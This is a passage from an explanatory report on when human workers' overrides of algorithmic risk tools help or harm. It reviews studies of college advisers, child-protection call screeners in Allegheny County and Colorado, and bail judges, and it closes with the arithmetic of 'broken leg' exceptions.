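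A doctor who admits a patient is partly making a prediction, but a college adviser is trying to change what happens. Schechtman, Brandon and colleagues (2025) adapted the swap test to the adviser's situation in *Discretion in the Loop*, using unusually detailed records from Georgia State University.

The records come from a randomised trial of Monitoring Advising Analytics to Promote Success (MAAPS), a programme that combined an early-warning system, regular reviews of students' degree plans and prompt help from advisers. At Georgia State, 520 students received MAAPS advising and 517 received the university's standard advising. After four years, MAAPS students had six more credits and grade averages 0.16 points higher. After six years, the programme had raised the graduation rate by 7%. There were no significant positive effects at the other ten institutions in the trial.

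These results are good evidence for the programme at Georgia State, but they cannot show how much the advisers' own knowledge contributed. MAAPS advisers also had the software, special training, and about 150 students each, half the university's usual number.

Schechtman and colleagues used the advisers' logs to study what the advisers knew. The five MAAPS advisers recorded 5,269 meetings, ticked which of 20 listed actions they had taken, and wrote 1,888 comments. In one case, a student had a health condition that made long walks difficult, so the adviser looked for classes close together.

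Schechtman and colleagues use three criteria to define what they call expertly targeted action. Let A = 1 if the adviser takes an action, let Y = 1 if the student then does well, and let v be an outside fact about the student, such as the health condition. The benefit of the action for a student with that fact is

B(v) = P(Y = 1 | do(A = 1), X, v) − P(Y = 1 | do(A = 0), X, v)

The "do" means that the formula compares what would happen to the same kind of student with and without the action. The action is expertly targeted if:

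- it helps the student, so B(v) is above zero;
- the outside fact makes the adviser more likely to take it;
- it helps more because of that fact, so B(v) is greater than the benefit for a similar student without it.

The compact timetable would meet all three criteria if it helped the student, the adviser chose it because of the health condition, and it would have been less helpful to a student who walks easily.

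Schechtman and colleagues prove that researchers cannot establish all this from records of inputs, actions and outcomes. A version of their proof uses only eight students. Suppose four have a special circumstance, and the adviser acts for all four and they all do well. She also acts for two of the others, and one of them does well. The two students she leaves alone do badly. In total, she acts for six students, and five do well.

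Now suppose nobody has a special circumstance. The adviser picks six of the eight students at random, and the action works for five of them. The records are the same, but this adviser had no outside information.

### Which actions passed the test

The researchers could still test for something weaker. They matched students on facts known at enrolment, such as high-school grades, test scores and family finances, then swapped the advisers' actions between matched students. Removing students with missing data left 424 students and 3,507 meetings.

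They tested whether each action was linked to either better or worse results. Good advisers may concentrate on students in trouble, so an action that helps can still be associated with poor results. Five of the 20 actions had a statistically significant association after a correction for the number of tests.

| Adviser's action | Associated with | Corrected p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Develop or review a degree plan | Grade average of at least 3.5 that term | 0.040 |
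| Tell the student to make an appointment | Lower grades that term | 0.040 |
| Tell the student to correct a schedule | Lower grades that term | 0.04995 |
| Discuss problems with progress towards the degree | Lower grades that term | 0.04995 |
| Discuss a recommended schedule | Enrolment the next term | 0.040 |

Two of the five only just passed, and one of these, correcting a schedule, narrowly failed an alternative version of the test. None of the advisers' first-year actions passed when the researchers looked at results after four years, perhaps because so much else happens in between.

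The five types of action account for 5,615 of the 8,385 actions that advisers logged, or 67%. Schechtman and colleagues therefore estimate that two in three actions were plausibly targeted with outside information. However, the figure counts every use of these five types, and advisers routinely discussed a recommended schedule with most students. It is better read as the share of actions that might have been targeted than as an estimate of how many were.

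### Necessary but not sufficient

Passing the test is necessary for expertly targeted action, under the mild assumption that two effects don't happen to cancel out exactly. If advisers choose an action because of an outside fact that makes it work better, actions and outcomes will be associated among similar students. The test can still miss a real effect if the action is rare, because swapping will seldom change anything.

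Passing this test is not enough, because the same association can arise in other ways. An action may help every student equally, in which case the adviser's choice of student adds nothing. An adviser may correctly identify students in trouble but give them useless advice. The student may also have prompted the action. Students who ask about next term's classes probably already plan to return, so discussing a schedule with them will predict enrolment even if the discussion has no effect.

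Another problem is that the researchers matched students only on facts from enrolment. They didn't have the risk scores that advisers saw, and they left out later grades because the test isn't suited to repeated measurements. An adviser who read last term's transcript and warned a struggling student could therefore pass the test without using any information that an early-warning system couldn't also use.

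The comments help rule out some of these explanations. Advisers mentioned family pressure, unstable housing and doubts about a particular maths course, and they sometimes advised against what the student wanted. One persuaded a student who wanted a break from maths to take the class anyway and stay on track. Such details would be hard to find in administrative data. But of the 166 reasons given for telling students to make an appointment, 109 concerned low engagement, mostly missed or unscheduled appointments. A university could easily give a model that information.

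The study makes it likely that advisers used outside information, but its evidence that students did better as a result is less convincing. Schechtman and colleagues call the evidence suggestive and propose randomly assigning students to advisers in future trials.

### When knowledge would change the decision

A worker's outside information may be real but never strong enough to change what she should do. Shah, Mandal and Azhar (2026) therefore argue in *Residual Expertise Is Not Decision Value* that tests such as Alur and colleagues' measure the wrong thing for an organisation that must decide when to pay for human review.

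They propose a measure called boundary regret, which is the loss from sticking with the model's choice after hearing what the human knows:

boundary regret = expected gain from the best action − expected gain from the model's action

Both gains use the updated belief, which includes the human's information. If the model's action is still the best one, boundary regret is zero. Shah and colleagues prove that the average boundary regret equals the value of consulting the human.

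In the earlier hotline example, the score is 20%, and a call to the school reveals a risk of either 65% (with probability 0.25) or 5% (with probability 0.75). Closing a report counts as zero, and investigating it counts as a gain of b minus the threshold, where b is the estimated risk at that point.

At a 30% threshold, the model recommends closing. If the call reveals a risk of 65%, investigating gains 0.65 − 0.30 = 0.35. If it reveals 5%, closing is still right, so the call gains nothing. A quarter of calls reveal the higher risk, so the average gain per call is 0.25 × 0.35 = 0.0875. This matches the earlier calculation, in which the calls reduced the loss on 100 reports from 140 units to 52.5, or by 0.875 units per report, because one unit here equals ten of those units.

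At a 70% threshold, the call is worth nothing because even a 65% risk is too low to justify an investigation. At a 15% threshold, the screener would investigate based on the model's forecast alone, and the call is worth 0.75 × 0.10 = 0.075 because it sometimes shows that the screener should close the report instead. The call improves the forecast by the same amount in all three cases.

Information adds value only when it changes the screener's choice. If she would investigate regardless of what the school said, or close the case regardless, the call doesn't change her expected gain, because her updated beliefs average out to the original 20%.

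### Radiologists at three thresholds

Shah and colleagues tested the idea on 500 chest X-rays that five radiologists had read for five conditions, such as an enlarged heart or fluid around the lungs. For each radiologist, the researchers treated the majority view of the other four as the correct answer. The radiologists' readings considerably improved an existing image classifier's forecasts.

The researchers then varied the relative weight of missed conditions and false alarms. At a threshold of 1/2, the two errors are equally bad. At 1/6, a missed condition is five times as bad as a false alarm, and at 5/6, a false alarm is five times as bad as a missed condition.

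| Threshold | Average correlation between the improvement in forecasts and boundary regret | Strongest disagreements with zero boundary regret |
|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | +0.48 | 11.2% |
| 1/6 | −0.05 | 28.3% |
| 5/6 | −0.11 | 97.4% |

The right-hand column covers the 10% of cases in which the radiologist and the model disagreed most. At a threshold of 1/2, in all 25 combinations, the individual readings that improved the forecast most also tended to be the most valuable for the decision. At 5/6, the model rarely gave a probability near the threshold, and hardly any reading was enough to change the decision. Eighteen of the 25 combinations had no boundary regret, so the correlation of −0.11 comes from the other seven and means little by itself.

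This matters when radiologists have time to review only some of the images. With a threshold of 1/2 and time for one image in ten, choosing images by expected boundary regret improved the average result by 0.088 per image, where a correct decision counts as 1. Choosing the images closest to the threshold improved it by 0.074, and choosing those where the radiologist was expected to add the most information improved it by 0.046. At a threshold of 5/6, every practical method gained about 0.003 or less.

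These results support the central argument, but they come from only five readers, and the "correct" answers were colleagues' opinions. Boundary regret is also an upper limit on what human review could achieve. Reaching it requires accurate estimates of both the original and the updated risk, and staff who act on them correctly. Shah and colleagues contrast boundary regret with a framework by Guo and colleagues that divides the value of an AI prediction among its inputs.

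### What each method can establish

The choice of method depends on what a researcher wants to know and which outcomes are available.

| Method | What it can establish | What it cannot establish |
|---|---|---|
| Comparing lenient and strict judges | Whether stricter judges detain the riskiest of the people whom others release | How people would behave if every judge detains them |
| Predicted judge | Whether unrecorded influences help or harm decisions on balance | Whether some useful knowledge exists among the noise |
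| Swap test for predictions | Whether experts have information that the model inputs lack, if their decisions don't affect the outcome | How much the information is worth, or whether a developer could record it |
| Swap test for actions | Which actions might be expertly targeted | Whether the actions helped, or why workers chose them |
| Boundary regret | How much the information could improve decisions at a given threshold | Whether workers would achieve that improvement in practice |

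To find out whether its workers' overrides improve outcomes, an organisation needs some cases in which chance, not the worker's judgment, determines who decides or whether an override is allowed. It can run a randomised trial or, failing that, find a natural experiment, such as a court rota or a change in the rules.

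## What happened when child protection workers overrode the risk score?

Researchers have studied this question using a software fault and a randomised trial. The fault gave call screeners in Allegheny County wrong AFST scores until February 2019. In the trial, which took place in Colorado, teams of workers could see the risk scores of some families but not others.

### Wrong scores in Allegheny County

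The fault made some of the AFST's queries to county databases return zero when the true number was higher, so the score on the screen was often too low. Screeners didn't know about the fault, but they could open the databases themselves and read the correct records.

*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) compared the displayed scores with scores recalculated from the correct inputs. The data run from January 2015, 19 months before the tool's launch, to December 2017. The study excluded reports without a score, reports the county had to investigate by law, and reports about families already under investigation. This left 11,802 reports on which staff had a choice.

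Staff did pay attention to the tool. It flags a report when the removal score is high enough, and only a supervisor can override the flag. Before the launch, staff investigated 58% of the reports that would have scored this high. Afterwards they investigated 71% of such reports, although the overall investigation rate stayed at about 45%.

The fault made it possible to test whether staff followed the score blindly. Reports with the same displayed score were investigated at very different rates depending on their correct score. If staff had followed the displayed score blindly, those rates would have been the same.

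| Reports | Share investigated |
|---|---|
| Displayed score of 11 to 15, correct score higher | Almost 60% |
| Displayed score of 11 to 15, correct score the same or lower | About 30% |
| All reports with a flag on the screen | 66% |
| Reports with a flag on the screen by mistake | 57% |

Among reports that should have had a flag, the investigation rate hardly varied with the displayed score, even when the displayed removal score was more than 12 points too low.

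The evidence about scores that were too high is weaker. The 57% in the table, which looks like resistance to mistaken flags, is based on very few reports. In a later paper with the same main title and a slightly different sample, Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova counted only 41 mistaken flags among 10,946 reports. They compared these with unflagged reports that had similar correct scores, allowing for the screener, the month and the type of allegation. Staff were more likely to investigate the wrongly flagged reports, and those investigations led to services less often. Neither difference met the researchers' strict standard for statistical significance, but one would expect both if staff sometimes followed mistaken flags.

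Scores that were too low were far more common, at 53% of the sample. Most errors were small, and only about a tenth of scores were off by more than five points.

### Did screeners detect the errors?

De-Arteaga and colleagues think staff did well mainly because they could hear the call and read the original records. Many had also learned the job before the score existed, so they knew how to interpret a family's file without it.

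Screeners may have overridden wrong scores without noticing the error. Suppose a family has four earlier reports but the software counts none, which lowers the score from 18 to 12. A screener who reads the file and investigates because of those four reports has overridden the score without suspecting a fault. Before the launch, screeners already investigated families with higher recalculated scores more often, so their judgments partly agreed with the model's scores. They would therefore have produced part of the pattern by reading files as they had before.

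Much of this was probably screeners correcting wrong inputs. The model already uses the number of earlier reports, and the screener merely had the correct number. Details from the call may also have given screeners information the model lacked, but the study can't separate the two effects. It is good evidence that people can protect families from a software failure, but weaker evidence that they have information a working model lacks.

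The study also can't establish that children were better off. Its main measure is the correct AFST score, which is itself only a prediction. De-Arteaga and colleagues checked how often investigations led the county to accept a family for services. Among investigated families with a displayed score of 11 to 15, the county accepted more than half when the score was too low and 15% otherwise. This supports the screeners' choices, but accepting a family for services is the agency's own decision and may not prevent any harm. This outcome is also unknown for families whose reports staff closed.

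Another difficulty is that Fogliato and colleagues could partly predict the size of the error from other facts about the case, so the errors were not random. Families whose scores were too low may have been in more danger than even their correct scores implied. Screeners who responded to that danger would then seem to have been correcting the score.

### Newer screeners followed the score more closely

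If having worked without the tool helped staff to catch errors, human review might become a weaker safeguard as those staff leave. Cheng and Chouldechova (2022), in *Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making*, compared 76 Allegheny screeners who handled 28,736 reports between December 2016 and December 2019. Senior screeners had handled at least 300 reports before the tool's launch and at least 300 after it. Junior screeners had started after the launch and handled at least 300. The rest were classed as temporary staff.

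The table shows changes in the chance of an investigation after adjusting for the allegations, the people involved, the month and the supervisor. The last column covers unflagged reports that were made during the fault and had both scores available.

| Screeners | Number | Share of reports | Change for each extra point on the score | Change when the displayed score was too low |
|---|---|---|---|---|
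| Senior | 11 | 41% | +0.8 percentage points | +13.8 percentage points |
| Junior | 16 | 34% | +1.1 percentage points | +14.8 percentage points |
| Temporary | 49 | 25% | +0.7 percentage points | +14.0 percentage points |

Between a score of 1 and a score of 20, the chance of an investigation rose by about 15 percentage points for senior screeners and 21 for junior ones. Junior screeners also investigated less overall. According to the estimates, they were about 10 points less likely than senior screeners to investigate a report with a score of 1, but only 4 points less likely at a score of 20, so the two groups differed most over low-scoring reports.

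Temporary staff's decisions tracked the score about as loosely as senior screeners' did, which makes it harder to conclude that people who learn the job with a score come to depend on it. Case assignment may also matter. Supervisors told the researchers that they sometimes gave more complex reports to experienced staff, and the data do not include everything that makes a report complex.

Cheng and Chouldechova didn't measure the quality of decisions, so following the score more closely may have been an improvement. Senior screeners may have been using knowledge that juniors lacked, or investigating too many low-risk families out of habit.

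The results are partly reassuring for an office with high turnover. Junior screeners were as likely as senior ones to investigate when the displayed score was too low, so catching these errors did not depend on having worked without the tool. But senior screeners still handled two fifths of the office's reports, and it is unknown whether newcomers would do as well without senior colleagues to learn from.

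Turnover could also change how closely an office follows the score, even if the tool and rules stay the same. Adherence will rise as workers like the junior screeners replace workers like the senior ones. A manager who sees only the trend might think the model had improved or that staff had learned when to trust it. Cheng and Chouldechova recommend training that preserves what experienced workers know, and De-Arteaga and colleagues raise the possibility of teaching new staff to use the underlying records.

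### A randomised trial in Colorado

The Allegheny studies have no measure of harm independent of the child protection agency. Grimon and Mills (2026) obtained one in *Better Together?* by linking a large Colorado county's child protection records to statewide hospital records. Their trial ran from November 2020 to March 2022 and included 4,681 children named in 2,832 reports.

In this county, teams of about five workers meet each weekday morning to decide which reports to investigate. They read the allegation aloud, look up the family's history and discuss the case until they agree. For families in the intervention group, the team could also consult a tool that, like the AFST, scored each child's risk of removal from 1 to 20. Teams discussed families in the control group the same way but without a score. If someone reported a family again, it stayed in its original group.

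Using the tool was voluntary, and it made no recommendation, so a team overrode it only by making a different decision from the one the score alone would imply, such as closing a report with a score of 20. Teams recorded the score in 73% of the cases where it was available, but they may have looked at it more often.

Access to the tool left the investigation rate at about 30%, but injury admissions, which include emergency room visits, fell by 21%, from 0.17 to 0.13 per child. This result is somewhat uncertain, with a p-value of 0.068, just above the usual limit of 0.05. Grimon and Mills put more weight on a harm index that combines six kinds of hospital visit, including injuries, drug exposure and emergencies that better care might have prevented. The index fell by 0.05 standard deviations (p = 0.046). For comparison, children whom the agency removed from home during the trial scored 0.46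 standard deviations higher on the index than other children.

The share of children with extremely high harm, defined as the top 1% of the whole sample, fell from 1.5% to 0.6%. This is the most striking result, but Grimon and Mills had not registered this measure in advance, only the six kinds of visit it combines. Most other ways of combining them gave similar results, although the 13% fall in the number of distinct visits was less certain (p = 0.10).

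All six kinds of visit became less common, which makes a chance result less likely. The tool was unavailable when the team tried to see the score for 11% of children in the intervention group, which provided an accidental check. These children fared no better than the control group. But the trial found no clear change in removals or in new reports to the hotline. Removals were so rare that the trial would probably have missed even a large effect on them.

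There were also problems with the randomisation. The organisation running the tool accidentally overwrote some families' assignments, and the researchers had to exclude 238 children. Another 80 switched from the control group to the intervention group during the trial. If we assume that the children who switched had no relevant hospital visits, the least favourable case for the tool, the estimated fall in the index shrinks to 0.04 standard deviations (p = 0.10). The trial is good evidence that the tool helped, but the size of the benefit is uncertain.

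### How the teams used the score

The chance of an investigation hardly varied with the score in either group, even though higher scores predicted more hospital visits. The teams therefore did not get this result by investigating more of the high-scoring children.

Teams became better at choosing which children to investigate, in ways that the score did not capture. Children whose reports they closed had less later harm when the tool was available, by 0.06 standard deviations, though this estimate is only marginally significant. The agency had not investigated these children, so the difference probably reflects which reports the teams chose to close. Among investigated children, the share with an injury that the agency discovered rose from 6% to about 11%. Investigators did not normally see the score, so it is unlikely to have made them search harder.

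One reason not to follow the score is that a high risk does not always make another investigation useful. Of the children in the trial with the highest score, the agency had investigated 30% in the previous year. A sudden change in a family with a shorter history may be a better reason to visit. Grimon and Mills suggest that teams were judging how much an investigation would help, while the model predicted only risk.

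They also propose that the score summarised the family's history and so freed the teams to think about the present. To test this, they searched the discussion notes for words about family structure, such as "sibling" and "custody", and words about time, such as "new", "prior" and "immediate". With the tool, the share of notes with a family word rose by 4.1 percentage points from 59% (p = 0.059), and the share with a time word rose by 4.3 points from 65% (p = 0.039).

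These changes fit the explanation but are far from proving it. The list of time words includes terms for both the past and the present, so the increase can't show that attention moved from one to the other. Some of the increase may come from teams talking about the history behind the score.

The fall in harm occurred almost entirely among reports whose notes expressed uncertainty. In separate comparisons, the same was true of reports discussed for at least 15 minutes and of those about children with a recent hospital visit that might indicate maltreatment. This pattern is better evidence that the tool saved mental effort, because a summary of the history that did so should help most with difficult cases like these. But the tool did not shorten discussions, so workers must have put any effort it saved into other parts of the same conversation.

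### Differences between groups of children

Without the tool, the harm index was higher for Black children, Hispanic children, girls and children in families receiving food stamps than for other children. Access to the tool appeared to narrow all four gaps, but each change could be due to chance.

| Group compared with other children | Estimated reduction in the harm gap | p-value |
|---|---|---|
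| Black children | 62% | 0.546 |
| Hispanic children | 82% | 0.164 |
| Girls | 80% | 0.101 |
| Children in families receiving food stamps | 55% | 0.172 |

An earlier version of the paper reported that the four changes were highly significant when tested together. Grimon and Mills have since traced that result to an error in how they used their statistical software. They now argue that, if one starts with no expectation either way, the estimates make it unlikely that the gaps by ethnicity, sex and income widened. They are more cautious about race, because the sample included only 170 Black children.

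The tool may also have reduced unnecessary investigations of Black children. Among children with below-median scores, teams without the tool were about 43 percentage points more likely to investigate a Black child than a non-Black child. With the tool, the gap was about 2 points. The change is statistically significant in the main analysis, but some of the groups compared contain as few as 23 children. The preregistered analysis, which uses the full range of scores, found a smaller reduction that was not significant. The result deserves a larger trial in a county with more Black families, particularly since Fogliato and colleagues found that the AFST left racial gaps in investigations largely unchanged.

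### Did teams with the tool beat the algorithm alone?

Grimon and Mills conclude that people and the algorithm together did better than either would have done alone. The trial directly supports the comparison with people alone, because it compared teams that had the tool with teams that didn't. It did not test the algorithm alone, because state law requires the agency to investigate some allegations and forbids it to investigate others, whatever the score. That comparison depends on two estimates of what would have happened if decisions had followed the score more closely.

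One estimate replaces the teams entirely. It takes the children in the control group, ranks them by score and imagines an investigation for the top 30%, which keeps the number of investigations the same. The researchers then work out each child's harm as follows:

| | Score would lead to an investigation | Score would lead to closing |
|---|---|---|
| **Team investigated** | Use the child's actual outcome | Assume that closing the report would have done no extra harm |
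| **Team closed the report** | Subtract an assumed benefit of investigation | Use the child's actual outcome |

The assumption in the top right favours the algorithm, because some of those children may have needed the investigation they received. Nobody knows how much an investigation would have helped the children in the bottom left, so Grimon and Mills try a range of values. They apply the same benefit to every child but never reduce harm below the level for a child with no relevant hospital visits.

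Teams with the tool had less harm than this imaginary algorithm for any benefit below one standard deviation, which covers the realistic range. But the difference was small enough to be due to chance, so the algorithm may do equally well. The estimate therefore doesn't justify the statement in the paper's abstract that people with the tool "would outperform algorithmic automation".

Assuming that every child benefits equally from an investigation could understate the algorithm's performance, if the children it selected would have gained more than average. The comparison also covers only one score, which predicts removals and ignores the current allegation. A model with better data, or one that predicted harm directly, might do better. Grimon and Mills calculate that a decision-maker with perfect foresight of harm could outperform the teams if investigations were effective enough.

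The other estimate concerns whether teams should have followed the score slightly more, for instance under a rule requiring an investigation at the highest scores. Grimon and Mills looked at children with a score of 20 whose reports the teams had closed. These children's later harm was almost 0.6 standard deviations above average in the control group, but only about 0.1 above average when teams could see the score. A compulsory investigation might have protected many of the children in the control group, but there was much less harm left to prevent when teams could see the score.

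The trial's most direct evidence about overrides is that teams that saw the highest possible score and closed the report anyway were mostly right that the child was not in unusual danger. This evidence is weak, since the difference between the two groups has a p-value of 0.070. The argument also assumes that a child's later harm is a good guide to what an investigation could have prevented. It does not cover low scores, where teams might have done better to close more reports.

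Using the score alone would have led to significantly more investigations of Hispanic and low-income children than the unaided teams carried out. Estimating who would have been investigated requires fewer assumptions than estimating overall harm, because it doesn't involve the effects of investigations. The case for keeping people in charge is also stronger on this measure.

### Why this setting may have favoured overrides

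Grimon and Mills point to several features of the county's system that may explain the good results. All the teams shared most of these features, so the trial can't show which ones mattered. There is little other evidence. Fitzpatrick and colleagues ran a similar trial at another agency, but pandemic disruption and a different method of randomisation left it unable to detect effects on children.

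Perhaps most importantly, the teams had information the model did not. The current allegation was not a model input, and its text never reached the state servers that calculated the score, so a team that relied on what the caller had just said was almost certainly using something the model lacked. The agency deliberately kept the model's inputs narrow, partly to remind workers that their own expertise still mattered. Leaving out facts may have made the score less accurate, but the trial did not compare models with narrow and broad inputs.

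The teams also **knew the model's inputs**. Their training used examples such as a child with no history but a clear allegation of sexual abuse, whose case the agency must investigate despite a low score. At the end of the trial, supervisors correctly recalled that the score summarised only the family's history. Allegheny screeners responded to faulty scores even though many hotline workers there did not know the model's inputs, so workers may not need this knowledge to catch errors. It is probably more useful for avoiding double counting, such as raising an estimate because of earlier reports that the score already reflects.

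Group discussion could help because one worker may remember a detail that the others missed, and because workers have to justify an override to their colleagues. The tool's benefits seemed somewhat greater in larger teams, but the differences in overall harm could have been due to chance. The trial did not assign team size randomly, and it included no workers who decided alone.

The Colorado teams could also depart from the score without asking for approval. In Allegheny County, the clearest hint that staff accepted scores that were too high came from mistaken flags, which made reports harder to close.

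## What happened when judges, parole officers and hiring managers overrode the algorithm?

The Colorado teams often departed from the score, and children fared better when teams could see it. Bail judges in a large mid-Atlantic city could also override an algorithm's recommendation, but most of them made worse decisions by doing so. Angelova and colleagues found this in 37,855 cases that 62 judges decided between October 2016 and March 2020.

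### What the judges saw

The city's algorithm adds up points for facts such as age and past convictions. It gives each defendant two scores from 1 to 6, one for the risk of missing a court date and one for the risk of a new arrest. It recommends detaining anyone with a 6 for new arrests, about 16% of defendants, and releasing everyone else, sometimes with regular check-ins.

Judges released 54% of the defendants the algorithm recommended detaining and detained 12% of those it recommended releasing, according to the National Bureau of Economic Research's study summary, *Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions* (2024). They still paid some attention to the advice, since release rates fell by nearly 14 percentage points at the score where the recommendation changed from release to detention. Albright (2025) estimates that a lenient recommendation to Kentucky judges raised the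 number of lenient decisions in marginal cases by 30–40%.

The judges in the mid-Atlantic city usually made up their minds from a written report before the hearing. The hearing took place by video, generally lasted less than five minutes, and rarely included questions from the judge. The report listed the algorithm's inputs and some facts the algorithm did not use, such as a full description of the charge, the defendant's address, and whether the defendant had a phone number. In about 10% of cases, a court officer had also noted an aggravating factor, usually a perceived threat to the community.

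Most of the information that the judges had and the algorithm lacked was therefore a few lines on paper. The results may not apply to workers who talk to the people involved, such as a call screener who can phone a child's school, because they have a better chance of learning something decisive.

### Comparing a judge with the algorithm at the same release rate

A strict judge will see less misconduct (missed court dates or new arrests before the case ends) than a lenient one because she releases fewer people. To compare skill rather than strictness, Angelova and colleagues asked how much misconduct there would have been if the algorithm had released the same share of defendants as the judge.

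Suppose a judge releases 80 of 100 defendants, and 14 of the 80 (17.5%) commit misconduct. If only 11 (13.8%) of the 80 defendants with the lowest risk scores would have done so, her choices raised the misconduct rate by 3.7 percentage points. This difference would be zero for a judge who overrides the algorithm only because she prefers a different release rate.

The difficulty is that some of those 80 low-scoring defendants were in jail, so nobody knows what they would have done. The researchers estimated the missing figure from the decisions of other judges:

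1. Take all defendants with scores at or below some cut-off.
2. For each judge, work out what share of these defendants she released, and what share of the released ones committed misconduct.
3. Plot the judges on a graph, draw a line through them, and extend it to an imaginary judge who releases everyone in the group.
4. Repeat this for other cut-offs, to cover the full range of judges' release rates.

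The method works because defendants got a judge more or less by chance, as in New York, because about 60 judges took turns in a court that never closes. The lines also had to be extended only a little, since at most of the cut-offs some judges released nearly everyone.

### Most judges did worse than the algorithm

On average, the judges' discretion raised misconduct among released defendants by 2.4 percentage points, or about 15%. Angelova and colleagues estimate that 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm at the same release rate and 10% did better. They also estimate that 69% did worse than a lottery that released the same number of people, but the standard error is 14 points, so the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 40% to 97%.

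The 2.4-point and 69% figures come from the 2023 working paper. The version Angelova and colleagues published in the *Review of Economic Studies* in 2025 repeats the 90% and 10% figures and still describes most judges' overrides as no better than random.

The city's figures suggest how judges with full reports could do worse than a lottery. Judges released 83% of defendants, of whom 15.9% committed misconduct, or about 13.2 cases per 100 defendants. Releasing everyone would have led to an estimated 14.7 cases per 100. Jailing 17 people therefore prevented about 1.5 cases, which implies that only 9% of the jailed defendants would have committed misconduct, a lower rate than among those released. The estimate is rough, since an error of one point in the 14.7 would move the 9% to about 3% or 15%. But even 15% would mean that the judges had jailed people who were no more likely than average to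 commit misconduct.

These results depend on extending the lines correctly. If one ignores the near-random assignment and allows for any outcome among jailed defendants, the share of judges who did worse than the algorithm could be anywhere from 0% to 98%. Angelova and colleagues also tried a cautious version that extends each line only as far as the most lenient judge and allows for any outcome among the remaining defendants, and found that at least 87% of judges still did worse than the algorithm.

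Another possible objection is that the judges had a different goal. The law in this city lets them consider only the risk of misconduct, but a judge might care more about violence than about missed hearings. The results were similar when the researchers counted only new violent arrests or weighted each type of misconduct by its cost to society. A more sophisticated algorithm would have outperformed an estimated 95% of the judges, so the city's simple points system was not unusually hard to outperform.

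### What the better judges did differently

Skill was fairly stable. Judges who did well in the first half of their cases tended to do well in the second half, with a correlation of 0.64 after an adjustment for statistical noise. The researchers also tested whether eight characteristics predicted skill, including experience, politics and how often the judge overrode the algorithm. Only a past job in law enforcement had a statistically significant association with poor performance, and one such result in eight tests could easily be luck.

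One judge's record is too noisy to grade with confidence, so the researchers sorted judges into two groups. They called a judge low-skill if there was at least a 90% probability that she did worse than the algorithm, and high-skill otherwise. The high-skill group includes some judges who probably did slightly worse than the algorithm, but its overall misconduct rate was still 1.5 percentage points lower than the algorithm's. The low-skill group's rate was 3.5 points higher than the algorithm's.

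High-skill and low-skill judges treated the model inputs almost identically. For example, both groups were 13 to 15 points less likely to release someone on probation or parole than the score alone would imply. Angelova and colleagues then used those inputs to build a model of each group's decisions, much like the predicted judge in the New York study. Following either model's decisions would have led to nearly the same amount of misconduct. High-skill judges did better than the model of their own decisions and low-skill judges did worse than theirs, so the difference between the groups must come from something outside the shared inputs.

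Low-skill judges were less willing to release people who had no phone number or lived in another state, although neither fact did much to predict misconduct. They were more willing to release people with an aggravating factor, which did predict misconduct. But the facts that the researchers could code from the written reports explain only about 1 point of the low-skill group's 3.5-point disadvantage and hardly any of the high-skill group's advantage, so nobody knows exactly what the better judges noticed.

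The evidence is clearer on what high-skill judges ignored. Judges occasionally heard the case of someone arrested for a homicide or another serious violent crime while on release. A judge can learn almost nothing about the next defendant from such a case, and usually a different judge had released the person. Yet over the next four shifts, low-skill judges' release rates fell by 5.6 percentage points, while high-skill judges' rates hardly changed. The extra detentions fell mainly on defendants whom the algorithm recommended releasing. Release rates were back to normal by the fourth shift, which suggests that the judges had not learned anything lasting about risk.

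The evidence about which outside facts help is weaker. Twenty-eight of the judges answered a survey about the factors they consider when deciding whether to require money bail. High-skill judges said they gave more weight than other judges to mental health, substance abuse and the defendant's finances, and less to demographic facts such as race. Both differences are borderline statistically significant. The answers are also self-reports and cover only money bail, which is one part of the decision, so Angelova and colleagues rightly call this evidence suggestive.

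Court records are consistent with this. Low-skill judges set money bail about 10 percentage points more often than high-skill judges for defendants with the same score. High-skill judges were 9 points more likely to require drug or alcohol treatment and 13 points more likely to require supervision. The word "skill" may also be misleading. If treatment or supervision prevents some misconduct, a judge who orders it will have less misconduct among the defendants she releases, even if she is no better at predicting who is dangerous.

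### When an override helps more often than it harms

The judges' results follow from some simple arithmetic. When a recommendation is a plain yes or no, overriding it turns every wrong recommendation into a right decision and every right one into a wrong decision. If a worker overrides n cases, and the model is wrong in a share w of them, the number of correct decisions changes by

n × w − n × (1 − w) = n × (2w − 1)

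If both kinds of error are equally bad, overrides help only if the model is wrong in more than half of the overridden cases. A model that is right 80% of the time overall can still be wrong that often in the cases a worker overrides, but only if she is good at spotting its mistakes.

Suppose the model is right in 800 of 1,000 cases, and a worker overrides it in 100. In 20 of those, she knows a fact the model lacks that almost settles the case, known as a "broken leg". The other 80 are ordinary cases in which she mistakenly thinks she has such a fact.

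| Overridden cases | Model was wrong | Model was right | Change in correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 real broken legs | 18 | 2 | +16 |
| 80 apparent broken legs | 16 | 64 | −48 |
| All 100 | 34 | 66 | −32 |

The number of correct decisions falls from 800 to 768. The worker was right in 18 of the 20 real broken-leg cases, and she will probably remember them. In the other 80 cases, she did no better than someone picking files at random.

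She could have raised up to 26 false alarms without losing her entire gain of 16 correct decisions. Each false alarm reduces the gain by 0.6 on average, because the model is right in 80% of ordinary cases and wrong in 20%. If the model were right in 90% of ordinary cases, each false alarm would reduce the gain by 0.8 on average, and 20 would eliminate it. As models improve, workers can raise fewer false alarms before they lose the gain, even if they are just as good at spotting real exceptions.

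The one-half rule changes when one error is worse than the other. In the hotline example, the break-even point for opening an investigation against the recommendation was a 30% chance that the model was wrong. Closing a report that the model recommended investigating is therefore justified only if the model is wrong more than 70% of the time.

### Why people see too many broken legs

The example quantifies an argument by Dawes and colleagues that people who can depart from a formula find too many exceptions. In one of the experiments they cite, by Arkes, Dawes and Christensen (1986), people had to say which baseball players had won an award. The researchers told them, correctly, that the player whose team had finished higher won 70% of the time. Choosing that player every time would have given 14 correct answers. People who knew a lot about baseball and people who knew little both averaged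 fewer than 14, and the more knowledgeable group did worse, apparently because they followed the rule less often.

Dawes ran a more realistic test on his own colleagues. The psychology department at Oregon planned to reject graduate applicants automatically if their grades and test scores were below a cut-off. Dawes told the admissions committee that the rule was already in force, but secretly sent it the applications of anyone below the cut-off who seemed to have a special strength that grades and test scores didn't reflect. The committee didn't rate any of these applicants highly enough to have a chance of admission. For every applicant below the cut-off with a special strength, there was another above it with a comparable strength.

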